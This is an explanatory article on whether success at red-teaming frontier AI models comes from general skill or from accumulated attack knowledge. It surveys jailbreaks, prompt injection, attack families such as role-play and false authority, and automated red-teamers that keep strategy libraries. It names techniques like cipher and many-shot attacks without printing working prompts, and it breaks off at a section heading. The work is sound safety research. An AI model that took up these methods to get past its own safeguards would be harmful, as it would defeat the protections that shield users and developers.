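# Is red-teaming frontier AI models a general skill or an accumulation of specific attack knowledge?

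## What red-teamers do and what the question asks

Red-teaming is the practice of trying to make an AI model or system behave dangerously, so that its developers can measure the fault or fix it. The name comes from war games in which American "blue teams" played against enemy "red teams". The term later spread to computer security, where it describes exercises in which people with hacking skills try to break into a particular physical or digital target. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the meaning is fuzzier in AI, where many people use the term for any group of testers trying to get unwanted outputs from a model.

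Much of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests and add classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor exchanges and block the dangerous parts. Red-teamers target the model together with whatever safeguards surround it.

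Some people break these targets far more often than others. They may have a general ability that works against any model, or they may have learned particular attacks that happen to work now. A developer who believes in general ability will look for talented people and keep them, while one who believes in specific attack knowledge will put more effort into collecting attacks, recording them and replacing those that stop working.

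### Who does the work

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how a campaign runs. The company decides which harms to look for, who will test for them, and which version of the model the testers will use. It gives the testers instructions and an interface, and afterwards turns their findings into repeatable tests. The testers record their prompts, the model's responses, the type of harm and how serious it seemed. In one such campaign, testers found that GPT-4o, when speaking aloud, would sometimes imitate the user's voice without being asked.

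Developers' own staff do some red-teaming, especially where legal or commercial secrecy keeps outsiders away. Hired experts do more of it, and their fields vary with the product. OpenAI prioritized natural science and cybersecurity for GPT-4, and disinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. Anthropic also pays crowd workers for adversarial testing, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1.

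Governments have teams too, at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These testers can know a great deal about a target before they start. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic says it gave them documents on how its safeguards worked, unprotected versions of the model, and live scores from the classifiers they were trying to evade. Members of the public who enter a bug bounty, a scheme that pays for reported flaws, usually work without such help. Anthropic values the bounties for the number and variety of reports, and specialist teams for finding subtler flaws that require deep technical knowledge.

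Other red-teamers enter contests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a prompt injection contest that 464 people entered. Some red-teamers are AI models, such as the one in OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again.

The label "red-teaming" covers very different activities. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 190 of them automated. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some exercises called for no particular expertise, and others for licensed professionals.

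### Jailbreaks, injections, families and rates

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. For example, if a bookshop's chatbot has been trained never to reveal the endings of detective novels, any message that gets it to name the murderer is a jailbreak. A message that works for most of the novels in the shop, with little change, is a *universal jailbreak*.

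Universal jailbreaks worry developers most. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the institute found one for every system it had tested. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reported at the end of June 2026 that nobody had yet found one for Fable 5 and that the model's known jailbreaks were minor.

A *prompt injection* is a set of hostile instructions, often hidden in material the model reads, that makes the model disobey its user or operator. Suppose the chatbot summarises customer reviews, and a publisher plants a review containing an instruction to recommend only that publisher's books. A customer who asks for a fair summary then gets an advertisement for those books.

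An *attack family* is a group of attacks based on the same idea. Asking the chatbot to play a character who has read the last chapter belongs to the role-play family, while pretending to be the novel's author belongs to false authority. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, which draws on interviews with dozens of practitioners, sorts their strategies into five kinds: changing the surface form of words, arguing or manipulating, shifting the context, moving into fiction, and higher-level ploys about how to conduct the exchange. The five kinds contain twelve strategies and 35 techniques. The choice of level affects the argument, because someone who has mastered all of "fiction" looks broadly skilled if one counts techniques but specialized if one counts the five kinds.

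*Attack success rate* is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which an attack works. If a tester sends the chatbot five messages about each of four novels, and six of the twenty messages succeed, with at least one success for three of the novels, the rate is 30% per attempt and 75% per novel. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates often count goals met, although the name suggests a count of attacks.

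### Four possible sources of success

*General skill* is ability that raises success on unfamiliar targets, regardless of which attacks the person or model already knows. A red-teamer with this skill might read refusals closely and guess well what to change. NVIDIA describes red-teamers who back off when they sense that a model is about to refuse, and keep pushing with small variations when they sense that it is close to complying.

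*Attack knowledge* is what an attacker has learned about particular attack families and targets. In practice it is hard to separate from skill, because red-teamers add what worked to their expertise and intuition and share it with colleagues. A lesson is attack knowledge if it helps only against one chatbot, and part of a red-teamer's general skill if it also helps with both chatbots and attack families that are new to them.

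*Subject expertise* is knowledge of the field in which people fear harm. A virologist who has never attacked a model may see at once that an alarming answer is scientifically worthless, while a gifted jailbreaker would report it as a success. Anthropic's draft scale for grading the severity of cyber jailbreaks has separate axes for expertise in hacking and expertise in handling language models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other.

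The last candidate is *number of attempts*. A mediocre attacker with a free weekend may outscore a brilliant one with an hour.

Two tests by UK AISI show how hard it can be to separate the effect of an attacker's knowledge and skill from the effect of a model's safeguards. An expert needed ten minutes to find and exploit a publicly known flaw in one model. Attacking another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. The later model had stronger safeguards, and experts attacked both, so the roughly fortyfold gap may reflect differences between the models more than the difference between knowing an attack and having to invent one.

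### A simple model

The Rasch model, a standard method in educational testing, separates a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. It sets the log-odds of a correct answer equal to the person's ability minus the question's difficulty (*Measuring student understanding in quantum computing*, 2026). Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A value of 0 means a 50% chance of success, and each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) applies the same model to AI agents that write software.

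The version below is this reference's own device for keeping the explanations apart, and its numbers are invented. It splits ability in two:

*log-odds that one attempt succeeds = general skill + knowledge of the attack family − difficulty of the target*

In this example, the target has a difficulty of 4. A generalist has general skill of 2 and no special knowledge. A specialist has general skill of 0, knowledge of role-play worth 3, and no knowledge of false authority. Both make 100 attempts in each family.

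| Attacker | Role-play | False authority | Expected successes in 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 2 + 0 − 4 = −2, a 12% chance | 2 + 0 − 4 = −2, a 12% chance | 24 |
| Specialist | 0 + 3 − 4 = −1, a 27% chance | 0 + 0 − 4 = −4, a 2% chance | 29 |

The specialist wins on points, and would win by more, 54 to 24, by spending all 200 attempts on role-play. Now suppose the developer fixes exactly the role-play attacks that the specialist knows, so that this knowledge is worth nothing. The specialist's expected total falls to about 4, while the generalist, who never relied on those attacks, still expects 24. (A fix that hardened the target against role-play of every sort would raise the difficulty for both.)

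Repeated attempts raise the chance of success. If attempts are independent and each has chance *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The generalist has a 72% chance of at least one success with false authority in ten tries. The specialist, who has no knowledge of that family, needs about 70 tries to have the same chance.

Real attempts are less independent than the formula assumes. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's system card, reported on a test of Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, on a graphical interface without safeguards. A single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth. Some test cases were probably easy to attack and others very hard, so repeated attempts helped little with the hard ones.

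The device has no term for subject expertise, which affects what an attacker thinks to ask for and whether they recognise a dangerous answer. It also adds skill to knowledge as if neither changed the value of the other, though a skilled person may well get more out of the same known attack than a less skilled one.

### Why total successes cannot settle it

A third attacker in the example, the collector, has general skill of 0 and knowledge worth 2 in both families. The collector's expected number of successes is 24, the same as the generalist's. More attempts in those two families would not tell them apart, because the formula depends only on the sum of skill and knowledge. In a family that neither has studied, the generalist still has a 12% chance of success, while the collector's chance drops to 2%. A leaderboard built on familiar attacks therefore cannot show whether the top attacker is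 a generalist or a collector.

Totals also depend on how many attempts people made and how they counted successes. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method got credit if the most harmful of 392 responses was judged harmful, while the second was judged on a single response. With 392 tries, an attack that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once in 98% of cases. An automated judge can also skew the results. In an example they construct, two models have the same true attack success rate of 50%, but a judge that is equally accurate on both reports 46% for one and 60% for the other.

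Even the wording of the task affects how often attacks succeed. Feffer and colleagues ran 22,500 attacks against five targets, using the same attacking model and method and varying only the instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm explicitly. If two human teams had been given such different instructions, an observer could easily have mistaken the effect of the instructions for a difference in talent.

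Red-teaming results also depend on the target. SC Media reported that a public bug bounty on Claude Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and produced two jailbreaks, each limited to a specific task. The low total could be due to weak attackers or a strong target, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

A better design gives every attacker the same targets and the same number of tries. *CWE-bench* (2026) did this with AI agents, giving them four attempts at each of 250 security tasks, and fitted a Rasch model to the results. For three tiers of agents, the predicted chance of success on the task of median difficulty was 77%, 61% and 42%. This ranks the agents' ability fairly, but a single score per agent doesn't show how much of that ability is skill and how much is remembered technique.

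### What each explanation predicts

Five kinds of observation could distinguish between the explanations. For each explanation, the table shows what one would expect to observe if it alone accounted for most red-teaming success.

| Observation | General skill | Attack knowledge | Subject expertise | Number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wins on unfamiliar targets? | The same people as before | New winners, unless old attacks transfer | People from the field being tested | Whoever tries most |
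| Do discoverers find the same flaws? | The best find most of what others find, and more | Mainly those who learned the same attacks | Mainly those from the same field | Easy flaws turn up repeatedly, whoever is looking |
| Do returns fall with time on one target? | Slowly, as the attacker adapts | Steeply, once the stock runs out | Once the attacker's field is covered | Success per attempt stays level |
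| Do written-down attacks let novices match experts? | No, a gap remains | Yes, for as long as the attacks work | Only if the novices know the field | Novices match experts without them, given equal tries |
| Does success drop after developers fix known attacks? | Briefly, until the attacker finds another way | Yes, until the attacker learns new attacks | Yes, but field experts keep their lead | Yes, though more tries make up some of the loss |

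These tests differ in strength. Overlap between discoverers is weak evidence, since many people will find an obvious flaw under any of the four explanations. Falling returns are ambiguous too, because even the most gifted attacker will run out of flaws to find in a target that has few. Performance on unfamiliar targets comes closest to the definition of general skill, but a new model doesn't count as unfamiliar if last year's role-play attacks still work on it.

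The effect of fixes is perhaps the easiest to observe, since developers already collect the data. OpenAI retested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and ran new rounds of automated red-teaming against it. The retests measure how well a stock of old attacks still works after the fixes, while the new rounds show what a capable attacker can still find. Comparing the two would be most informative if both used the same number of attempts.

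## The case that red-teaming is a general skill

Some red-teamers keep finding new attacks as developers fix the reported ones. Those who see red-teaming as a general skill conclude that these red-teamers have a way of thinking that remains useful after any particular attack is fixed, and that they could use it against a model they had never seen.

### The security mindset

The idea that red-teaming is a general skill is older than chatbots. In *The Security Mindset* (2008), the security expert Bruce Schneier recalls opening an ant farm with a friend. The box held no ants, only a card for mailing an address to the manufacturer. His friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone whose address you wrote on the card.

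Engineers think about how to make things work, whereas people with the security mindset think about "how things can be made to fail". In one of Schneier's examples, a student collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name and realised that a thief could do the same. Noticing this problem takes no domain expertise, although working out whether the dealer's insurance would cover the loss does. Schneier considers the noticing more important.

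Schneier suspects that teaching someone cryptography or safecracking is far easier than teaching the security mindset. A University of Washington course nevertheless aimed to teach it by having students write security reviews of things like traffic lights and safe deposit boxes. A general skill need not be innate, but it may still be hard to write down. A character in Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* calls the mindset "not entirely effable". If that is right, a novice with a handbook of attacks would still lack something that the expert has.

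Schneier argues from examples and offers no measurements. Someone who spots weaknesses in a car dealership may not spot them in a language model.

### What practising red-teamers describe

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who attacked language models by hand. PLOS ONE published the study in January 2025, but the interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, when companies had hardly any formal red teams for language models. The researchers first approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each interviewee to suggest others.

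The group's skill at attacking models didn't come from a particular degree or profession. Its members included professors, software engineers, a game designer, an artist, a penetration tester (someone who breaks into computer systems to test them) and a person who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Eight had doctorates, two had gone no further than high school, and one had dropped out of community college.

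Inie and colleagues used grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation from what people say instead of testing a hypothesis chosen in advance. They recorded about 27 hours of video and asked interviewees to demonstrate an attack live, hoping to bring out knowledge that people use but can't state. They attached 265 different tags to more than 2,000 passages and grouped the tags into 16 categories. They mostly avoided counting how many people held each view, so the study can show that a way of working exists, but not how common it is or whether it succeeds.

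One feature they identified is an "alchemist mindset". Interviewees compared their work to magic, or to mixing ingredients without knowing why the mixture works. One disliked the word "toolbox", because people know what a tool is for, and preferred to think of a pile of unlabelled powders and potions. On this account, a good red-teamer is good at experimenting, which means trying something, looking closely at the response, and changing the plan mid-attempt.

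Such a person should cope well with change, and the interviewees faced plenty of it. Each task was new to them because either the goal or the model was new, and during the study they watched developers block strategies from week to week. None of them doubted that red-teaming would keep succeeding. Asked whether any model could eventually be provoked into misbehaving, one said yes and could not recall a failed attempt. If attacks stop working that quickly and the same people still succeed, they must be relying on something more durable than a list of attacks.

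This is the study's best argument for general skill, but almost everyone could break the models of early 2023, so breaking them is weak evidence of skill. People published failures within hours of each major release. UK AISI's expert later needed more than seven hours to break a single well-defended model.

The interviews can also be used to support the opposing view. The twelve strategies and 35 techniques in NVIDIA's list come from them, and a newcomer can learn from a list. Inie and colleagues add that techniques often go out of date sooner than strategies. Someone who thinks red-teaming is accumulated attack knowledge would say that experts simply know strategies, which stay useful longer. Someone who thinks it is a general skill would answer that "fiction" is too broad to be a recipe, and that it takes skill to turn it into something that works on a new model.

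### Two prize-winners explain themselves

In August 2024 the hacking convention DEF CON held its second Generative Red Team contest. The target was OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, with a second model guarding it. Contestants had to show that OLMo behaved worse than suggested by its model card, the document describing its abilities and limits.

*How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* (Shea-Blymyer, 2024) describes how a research fellow at CSET won the grand prize. Shea-Blymyer began with an ordinary jailbreak, which earned a small bounty. The organisers then introduced a harder tier, which required evidence of a substantial flaw from hundreds of samples. After talking to one of them, Shea-Blymyer decided to attack the model card for OLMo, the model being tested. The card did not mention legal advice, but OLMo gave it freely and summarised laws that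 did not exist. The organisers added a warning to the card and awarded the submission the grand prize because it showed that the model was unsuitable for a whole class of uses.

Shea-Blymyer credits three abilities, and they are not equally general:

- The most important was understanding the difference between a flaw and a vulnerability. The definitions belonged to this contest, but asking what a document fails to cover is Schneier's habit of mind, and it would be useful against other targets.
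- Another was a broad understanding of what language models can do. Shea-Blymyer expected OLMo to invent things because language models in general did so. This is knowledge, but it doesn't depend on any attack family and it carries over to other models, for as long as they share the weakness.
- The last was a sense of which failures are likely to hurt people. Part of this is subject expertise. Shea-Blymyer recalled the story of a lawyer who had used ChatGPT for legal research, and thinks that lawyers themselves would be the best judges of such risks.

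Luck also played a part, since Shea-Blymyer did not know at first that OLMo's safeguards were supposed to stop it from giving any legal advice.

The other grand prize, for a body of work, went to Farley, who had much less experience of AI. In *Generative Red Team 2 Review*, he explains that he was used to reporting flaws in websites and had to ask the organisers what a model card was. He followed a routine that would suit almost any software: find out what the system does, learn how it normally behaves, then give it input that its makers did not expect. One of his findings led to a note in the model card that small changes to the text of a prompt could cut the refusal rate for malicious requests from 90% to between 66% and 72%.

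Farley was an outsider who won a prize against an unfamiliar kind of target, as the general-skill view would predict. However, a friend who researched jailbreaks had shared a collection of them with him before the contest. Some probably didn't help, because the interface took one prompt at a time, which ruled out attacks that depend on a conversation. Farley doesn't say how much the rest helped.

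### Does general ability predict performance at work?

Personnel psychologists have spent decades on the similar question of whether an employer should hire the cleverest applicant or the one who already knows the job. They use a correlation coefficient to measure how well a test predicts later performance, with 0 meaning the test is useless and 1 meaning it predicts perfectly. The square of the coefficient is the share of the variation in performance that the test accounts for.

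*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of this research and put the correlation between job performance and general mental ability, which is roughly what intelligence tests measure, at .51. For a long time psychologists regarded general mental ability as the best predictor of job performance. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) revised the estimate down to .31.

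The table compares the two sets of estimates. Each percentage is the chance that someone who scores in the top half on the test will also perform in the top half at work, assuming test scores and job performance both follow a bell curve. A useless test would give 50%.

| Predictor | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General mental ability | .51 (67%) | .31 (60%) |
| Job-knowledge tests | .48 (66%) | .40 (63%) |
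| Structured interviews | .51 (67%) | .42 (64%) |
| Work samples | .54 (68%) | .33 (61%) |

Most of the fall for ability comes from a change to a statistical correction. Researchers can measure job performance only in employees. If an employer hired only high scorers, their scores vary little and the test looks less useful than it is, so researchers adjust the correlation upwards. The right adjustment is large, about 67%, when the employer takes the top half of applicants on the test itself. But around 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom employers had almost always chosen on some other basis. Sackett and colleagues calculate that the right adjustment for these studies is usually under 10%, but earlier researchers had applied the large adjustment to them too.

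The estimate may fall further. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of 113 studies from this century that puts the correlation at .23, which would account for about 5% of the variation in performance. Other psychologists dispute the revision, arguing that results from studies of existing employees can need a large adjustment too. Sackett and colleagues accept that this can happen but think it implausible as the average case.

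On these figures, job knowledge predicts performance at least as well as cognitive ability does. This weakens the case for a general skill, but less than it seems to, because ability and job knowledge correlate at .48, so a knowledge test partly measures the ability that helped people learn. Ability also remains the best available predictor of success in long and expensive training, although nobody has yet recalculated the training figures in the same way. Sackett and colleagues expect ability to matter more for what people can do at maximum effort than for their average performance over months. Someone with a few hours to break a new model is learning quickly and working at maximum effort.

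Evidence from computer security is closer to red-teaming. In *Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers*, Lif, Sommestad and colleagues (2022) followed 27 Swedish conscripts through their training as cyber soldiers. Course results correlated at .61 with scores on a test of reasoning and related abilities, but at only .12 with scores on a test of computing knowledge. These figures are very rough because the sample was so small. The 95% ranges are about .30 to .80 for ability and −.27 to .48 for knowledge. The courses were also academic, which favours general intelligence. Lif and colleagues think the knowledge test might better predict performance in security exercises.

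They also describe a study of 139 people already working in cyber security, whose superiors rated their performance. Problem-solving ability correlated with the ratings at .29 and an orientation towards learning at .32. Technical knowledge had no statistically significant relationship with the ratings.

None of this research measured red-teamers, and general mental ability is not the same as general skill at red-teaming. A person could score highly on a reasoning test and never think of ways to misuse an ant farm. Computing knowledge is also different from a stock of jailbreaks. The research makes it plausible that general abilities help people learn security work, but it doesn't show how much of an advantage those abilities would give over a good collection of attacks.

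### Selection and false intuition

The main objection to the case for general skill is that most of the evidence comes from people who had already succeeded at red-teaming. If 90% of successful red-teamers were curious and persistent experimenters, but so were 90% of unsuccessful ones, those traits would not explain success. Inie and colleagues did not set out to interview unsuccessful red-teamers. The prize-winners' accounts have the same problem.

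Research on the security mindset itself has a similar weakness. For *The security mindset*, Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 professionals and divided the mindset into watching for anomalies, investigating them, and judging whether they matter. This is more precise than Schneier's description. But the researchers chose people who strongly identified as having the mindset, so they could not test whether those people find more flaws than their colleagues do.

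Practitioners may also be wrong about why they succeed. An expert who has seen hundreds of refusals might recognise a familiar pattern and experience it as a hunch, much as a strong chess player sees a good move without working it out. One red-teamer whom Inie and colleagues interviewed described intuition largely as "being able to make snap judgments about what techniques will work", which sounds a lot like attack knowledge. The researchers also say that the craft depends on "tacit and experiential knowledge", which still counts as knowledge even if practitioners can't put it into words.

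The variety of backgrounds is weaker evidence than it appears, for a similar reason. The artist and the professor had different educations, but they read the same posts and swapped ideas in the same online groups. One interviewee estimated that at most a dozen people on Twitter were active in red-teaming. Even the professional red-teamers among them, who began with an academic framework for attacking older kinds of AI, found that their expertise carried over less well than they had hoped, and they started over and built new tools as the Twitter users were doing.

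Defenders of general skill can accept much of this, since a remembered pattern still counts as general skill if it carries over to new models and attack families. They can also point out that a recognisable group of experts already existed at the time of the interviews, when widely used chatbots were only weeks old and nobody had years of practice against them. However, some of these experts had worked with earlier language models, and knowing a few attacks may have been enough to stand out when chatbots were so easy to break.

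Interviews cannot show whether red-teaming is a general skill, because a red-teamer with general skill and one who knows many attack patterns would describe the same hunches. A fair trial on unfamiliar targets could distinguish them if it included both successful and unsuccessful red-teamers.

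## The case that red-teaming is accumulated attack knowledge

Psychologists have traced much of chess masters' skill to memory, and the same may be true of red-teamers. On this view, someone who seems able to break any model has seen so many attacks and targets that new ones look familiar.

### What chess masters remember

The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters consider better moves than weaker players do, although they consider about as many and look about as far ahead. Masters can also rebuild a position almost perfectly after seeing it for five seconds.

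*Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) tested whether chess masters simply have better memories. A master, a good club player and a beginner looked at each position for five seconds, then tried to set up the pieces on an empty board. Some positions came from real games, and others had the pieces scattered at random. The table gives the approximate number of pieces each player placed correctly at the first attempt in middle-game positions.

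| Position | Master | Club player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a real game (24–26 pieces) | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Random | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

Chase and Simon's explanation is that masters remember *chunks*, familiar groups of four or five pieces. People can hold only about five items in mind at once, but five chunks cover 20 pieces or more. Scattered pieces form few familiar groups, so masters have to remember them one by one like everyone else.

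The master did not need to know the whole position to recall most of it. In a further test, he recalled 83% of the pieces in the four positions he recognised and 79% in the five he did not. Similarly, a red-teamer could benefit from experience without having a ready-made attack for the target. Recognising parts of the situation may be enough, such as a type of refusal they have overcome before.

The 1973 study tested only three players, and later studies changed the result for random positions. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, reviewed 13 experiments and found that the strongest players recalled more pieces than the weakest in all but the 1973 study. But the advantage was small. Players rated 400 points higher, a large gap in playing strength, recalled about one more piece from random positions and about five more from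 real ones.

Gobet and Simon also use chunks to explain this small advantage, which might look like general ability. Someone who knows tens of thousands of patterns will find a few of them by chance even on a random board. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found a similar effect in programming, with a correlation of .36 between programmers' expertise and their recall of programs with the lines shuffled. By analogy, a red-teamer who does slightly better than others on a very strange target may just know more patterns.

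The analogy has limits. Remembering a position differs from playing it, and a master would probably still beat a beginner from a random position by calculating ahead. A new language model also usually has a lot in common with earlier models, so it is much less strange than a random chessboard.

### Why training rarely carries over to distant fields

If people could train a general problem-solving skill, practice in one field should help in others. Research on learning distinguishes *near transfer*, to similar tasks, from *far transfer*, to very different ones. *Transfer of Learning* (Perkins and Salomon, 1992) gives the examples of a mechanic repairing a new car whose engine is much like earlier ones (near) and a chess player applying the principle of controlling the centre to politics (far). It reports that near transfer is much more common. In the 1920s, the psychologist Edward Thorndike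 found that studying Latin gave students no advantage in other subjects, and several later experiments found that learning to program did not improve general problem-solving.

*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) pooled experiments on children who had music lessons or practised memory tasks. Music lessons seemed to raise scores on other abilities by a modest 0.25 standard deviations when the comparison group did nothing special, but by only 0.03 when that group did some other new activity. For memory practice, the gains were 0.18 and 0.05, although performance on other memory tasks improved by about 0.45 in both comparisons. A reply, *Near and far transfer*, disputes a later analysis by the same researchers and puts the benefit of music at 0.23.

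These findings suggest that years of breaking into websites may do little for someone's ability to attack a language model. The professional red-teamers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed also found that their methods for older kinds of AI carried over poorly. But chatbots have more in common with one another. If the attack-knowledge view is right, experienced red-teamers should do well on new models that resemble old ones and struggle when the type of target changes.

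In *Are Cognitive Skills Context-Bound?* (1989), Perkins and Salomon argue that expertise combines general and specialised knowledge. In their later article, they say that skills carry over better when people have practised in varied settings or have put the underlying principle into words. In one line of research, people who had solved a puzzle usually failed to notice that a second puzzle had the same logic, but could use what they had learned once somebody pointed it out. A handbook of attacks could likewise help a red-teamer see connections they would have missed alone.

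### Hackers and testers

Looking for flaws in software is closer to red-teaming. For *Hackers vs. Testers* (2018), Votipka, Stevens and colleagues interviewed 25 people who do this work. Some were testers, who check software before its release, and the rest were white-hat hackers, who look for security flaws to report, often for a bounty.

Hackers and testers described similar processes. They gathered information about a program, worked out how it behaved, identified the parts an attacker could reach, and tried various inputs until they recognised a flaw. Yet their results differed, which Votipka and colleagues attribute largely to experience. Through bounties, practice exercises, jobs and other hackers, the hackers had come across a wider range of flaws than testers usually had. A tester who has never seen a certain kind of flaw may mistake its symptoms for a harmless glitch.

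This casts doubt on one argument for general skill. If ordinary testers follow much the same routine as Farley, the DEF CON prize-winner, that routine can't be what sets the best attackers apart. However, Votipka and colleagues interviewed the two groups but did not have them search the same program. People with a talent for finding flaws may also be more likely to become hackers, and would then gain the wider experience.

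### How attackers store and share what they know

If success depends on attack knowledge, people should be able to write much of it down and pass it on. Red-teamers already do this with lists, such as NVIDIA's 35 techniques, and collections of prompts. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in which more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts. The organisers published the prompts and a taxonomy of the attacks, and some teams built tools for sharing prompts internally.

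In the contest's practice area, 7.7% of prompts worked, compared with 83.2% of those entered for a score. The second figure is high because competitors mostly entered prompts that had already succeeded. A collection of such prompts likewise lets the next attacker skip most of the failures, at least while the target stays the same.

Automated red-teaming systems began to keep their own collections of attack knowledge. *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) mentions two systems from 2024. WildTeaming gathered jailbreak tactics that people had used in the wild, and *AutoDAN-Turbo* built a library of strategies, described in ordinary language, for use in later attacks. Many newer systems do something similar. Researchers can remove what such a system has learned and measure how well it attacks without it, which they could not do with a human expert.

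### The same attacker without its library

*Agent Against Agent* (2026) reports one of the cleaner tests, using an automated red-teamer for prompt injection called PIMiner. PIMiner has a long-term library of strategies and a memory of earlier cases in the same set of tests. With either Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the attacker, removing the library lowered the success rate, and so did removing the memory. Having either one alone was better than having neither. The library therefore added something that the attacker did not pick up from recent experience.

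Finding the right entry matters as much as having it. The system in *ASTRA* (2025) keeps separate libraries of strategies that worked, showed promise or failed. Without the library of successes, its average attack success rate fell to 58.6%. Performance fell further when the system kept its libraries but couldn't search them for relevant entries. *Genesis* (2025), which attacks AI agents that use the web, performed worst without its library, but the researchers had also removed the component that develops new strategies, so the drop can't be attributed to the loss of stored strategies alone.

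Specific lessons also seem to help more than general advice. *RedEvoAgent* (2026) tests the same attacker with no written guidance, with generic guidance written by humans, and with guidance that the system refined through experience. With the refined guidance, the attacker got the best results in every setting and made the fewest calls to attack tools. In *LoopTrap* (2026), the system's library of successful patterns became more useful as it grew.

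All these results come from researchers testing systems they had built themselves. The results may also understate the value of attack knowledge, because the language model that runs the attacker was probably trained on text about many jailbreaks, and removing the attacker's library does not remove that knowledge. For the same reason, the attacker's remaining success without the library is not a measure of general skill.

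### Inventing, choosing and adjusting

One objection is that somebody had to invent every attack in the library, and if inventing attacks takes general skill, the library is only a record of other people's skill.

The answer depends on which part of red-teaming one wants to explain. *Inventing* an attack family means being the first to think of something like role-play. *Choosing* means judging that role-play is more likely than false authority to work on the bookshop chatbot. *Adjusting* means rewriting the role-play after the chatbot refuses.

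Choosing which attack to use is the part of red-teaming that attack knowledge explains best. *RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) tested two attacks against three models. Each attack consisted of five messages that were written in advance and not changed in response to the target. One attack began with ordinary programming requests and the other with ordinary questions about security.

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Amazon Nova Pro |
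|---|---|---|---|
| Programming requests | 57.5% | 31.5% | 77.5% |
| Security questions | 85.0% | 53.0% | 44.5% |

An attacker seeking any unsafe answer would succeed 61% of the time on average by always using the security questions, and 72% of the time by knowing which attack suited which model, without inventing or adjusting anything. A new target has no such record, so RedTWIZ tries out its attacks first and plans from the results. Trusting a record too much can also mislead an attacker. When LoopTrap was made to always use the strategy that looked best at the start, its success rate fell by 6.1 percentage points, mainly because it stopped looking for alternatives.

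Attack knowledge is a less complete explanation for the ability to adjust an attack. The most basic version of PIMiner had no library and no memory of earlier cases, but it could still revise an attack after seeing the target's response. Knowing how similar refusals were overcome would help with this, as would reasoning well about the current one, and removing a library doesn't show how much each contributes.

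Inventing is the hardest part for this view to explain. Gautam and colleagues had an AI coding agent improve an attack program over 30 rounds, starting from nine known techniques, with GPT-4.1 as the target. They ran three versions, which differed in what the agent could change:

- When it could change only settings, such as how often to use each technique, the average success rate in the last 13 rounds was 46%.
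- When it could also add new techniques to the library, the rate was 64%. Its largest single gain came from adding advice about the specific target to its general instructions.
- When it could rewrite the whole program, the rate was 79%.

Choosing among the nine known techniques clearly wasn't enough. But the agent with the most freedom still built on them, since each of its eight new kinds of prompt combined two or more. The experiment also covered only one target.

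A separate run against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, which had stronger safeguards, seems more favourable to invention, although the agent may have remembered or been told about at least one of its new techniques. The original techniques succeeded only 1–2% of the time, and two new ones that Gautam and colleagues call inventions, a cipher attack and a many-shot attack, accounted for 97% of the successes. But AutoDAN-Turbo had already cited a paper called *Many-shot jailbreaking* in 2024, and the agent's instructions contained hints for attacking frontier models.

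Thousands of attackers can use an attack that one person invented, just as codebreakers could use differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers, without inventing it again. Accumulated attack knowledge could therefore explain most red-teaming success even if inventing attacks takes skill. AI can also invent attacks. In *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), a library of attacks proposed by an AI agent succeeded 78% of the time against Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 75% for a library of human attacks.

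This answer works less well for the best-defended targets, such as the model for which UK AISI's expert needed a new universal jailbreak. The expert may have built it from older attacks, but other experts knew those attacks too, and knowledge they all share can't explain why one of them finds a new combination first.

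## Two other explanations: subject expertise and number of attempts

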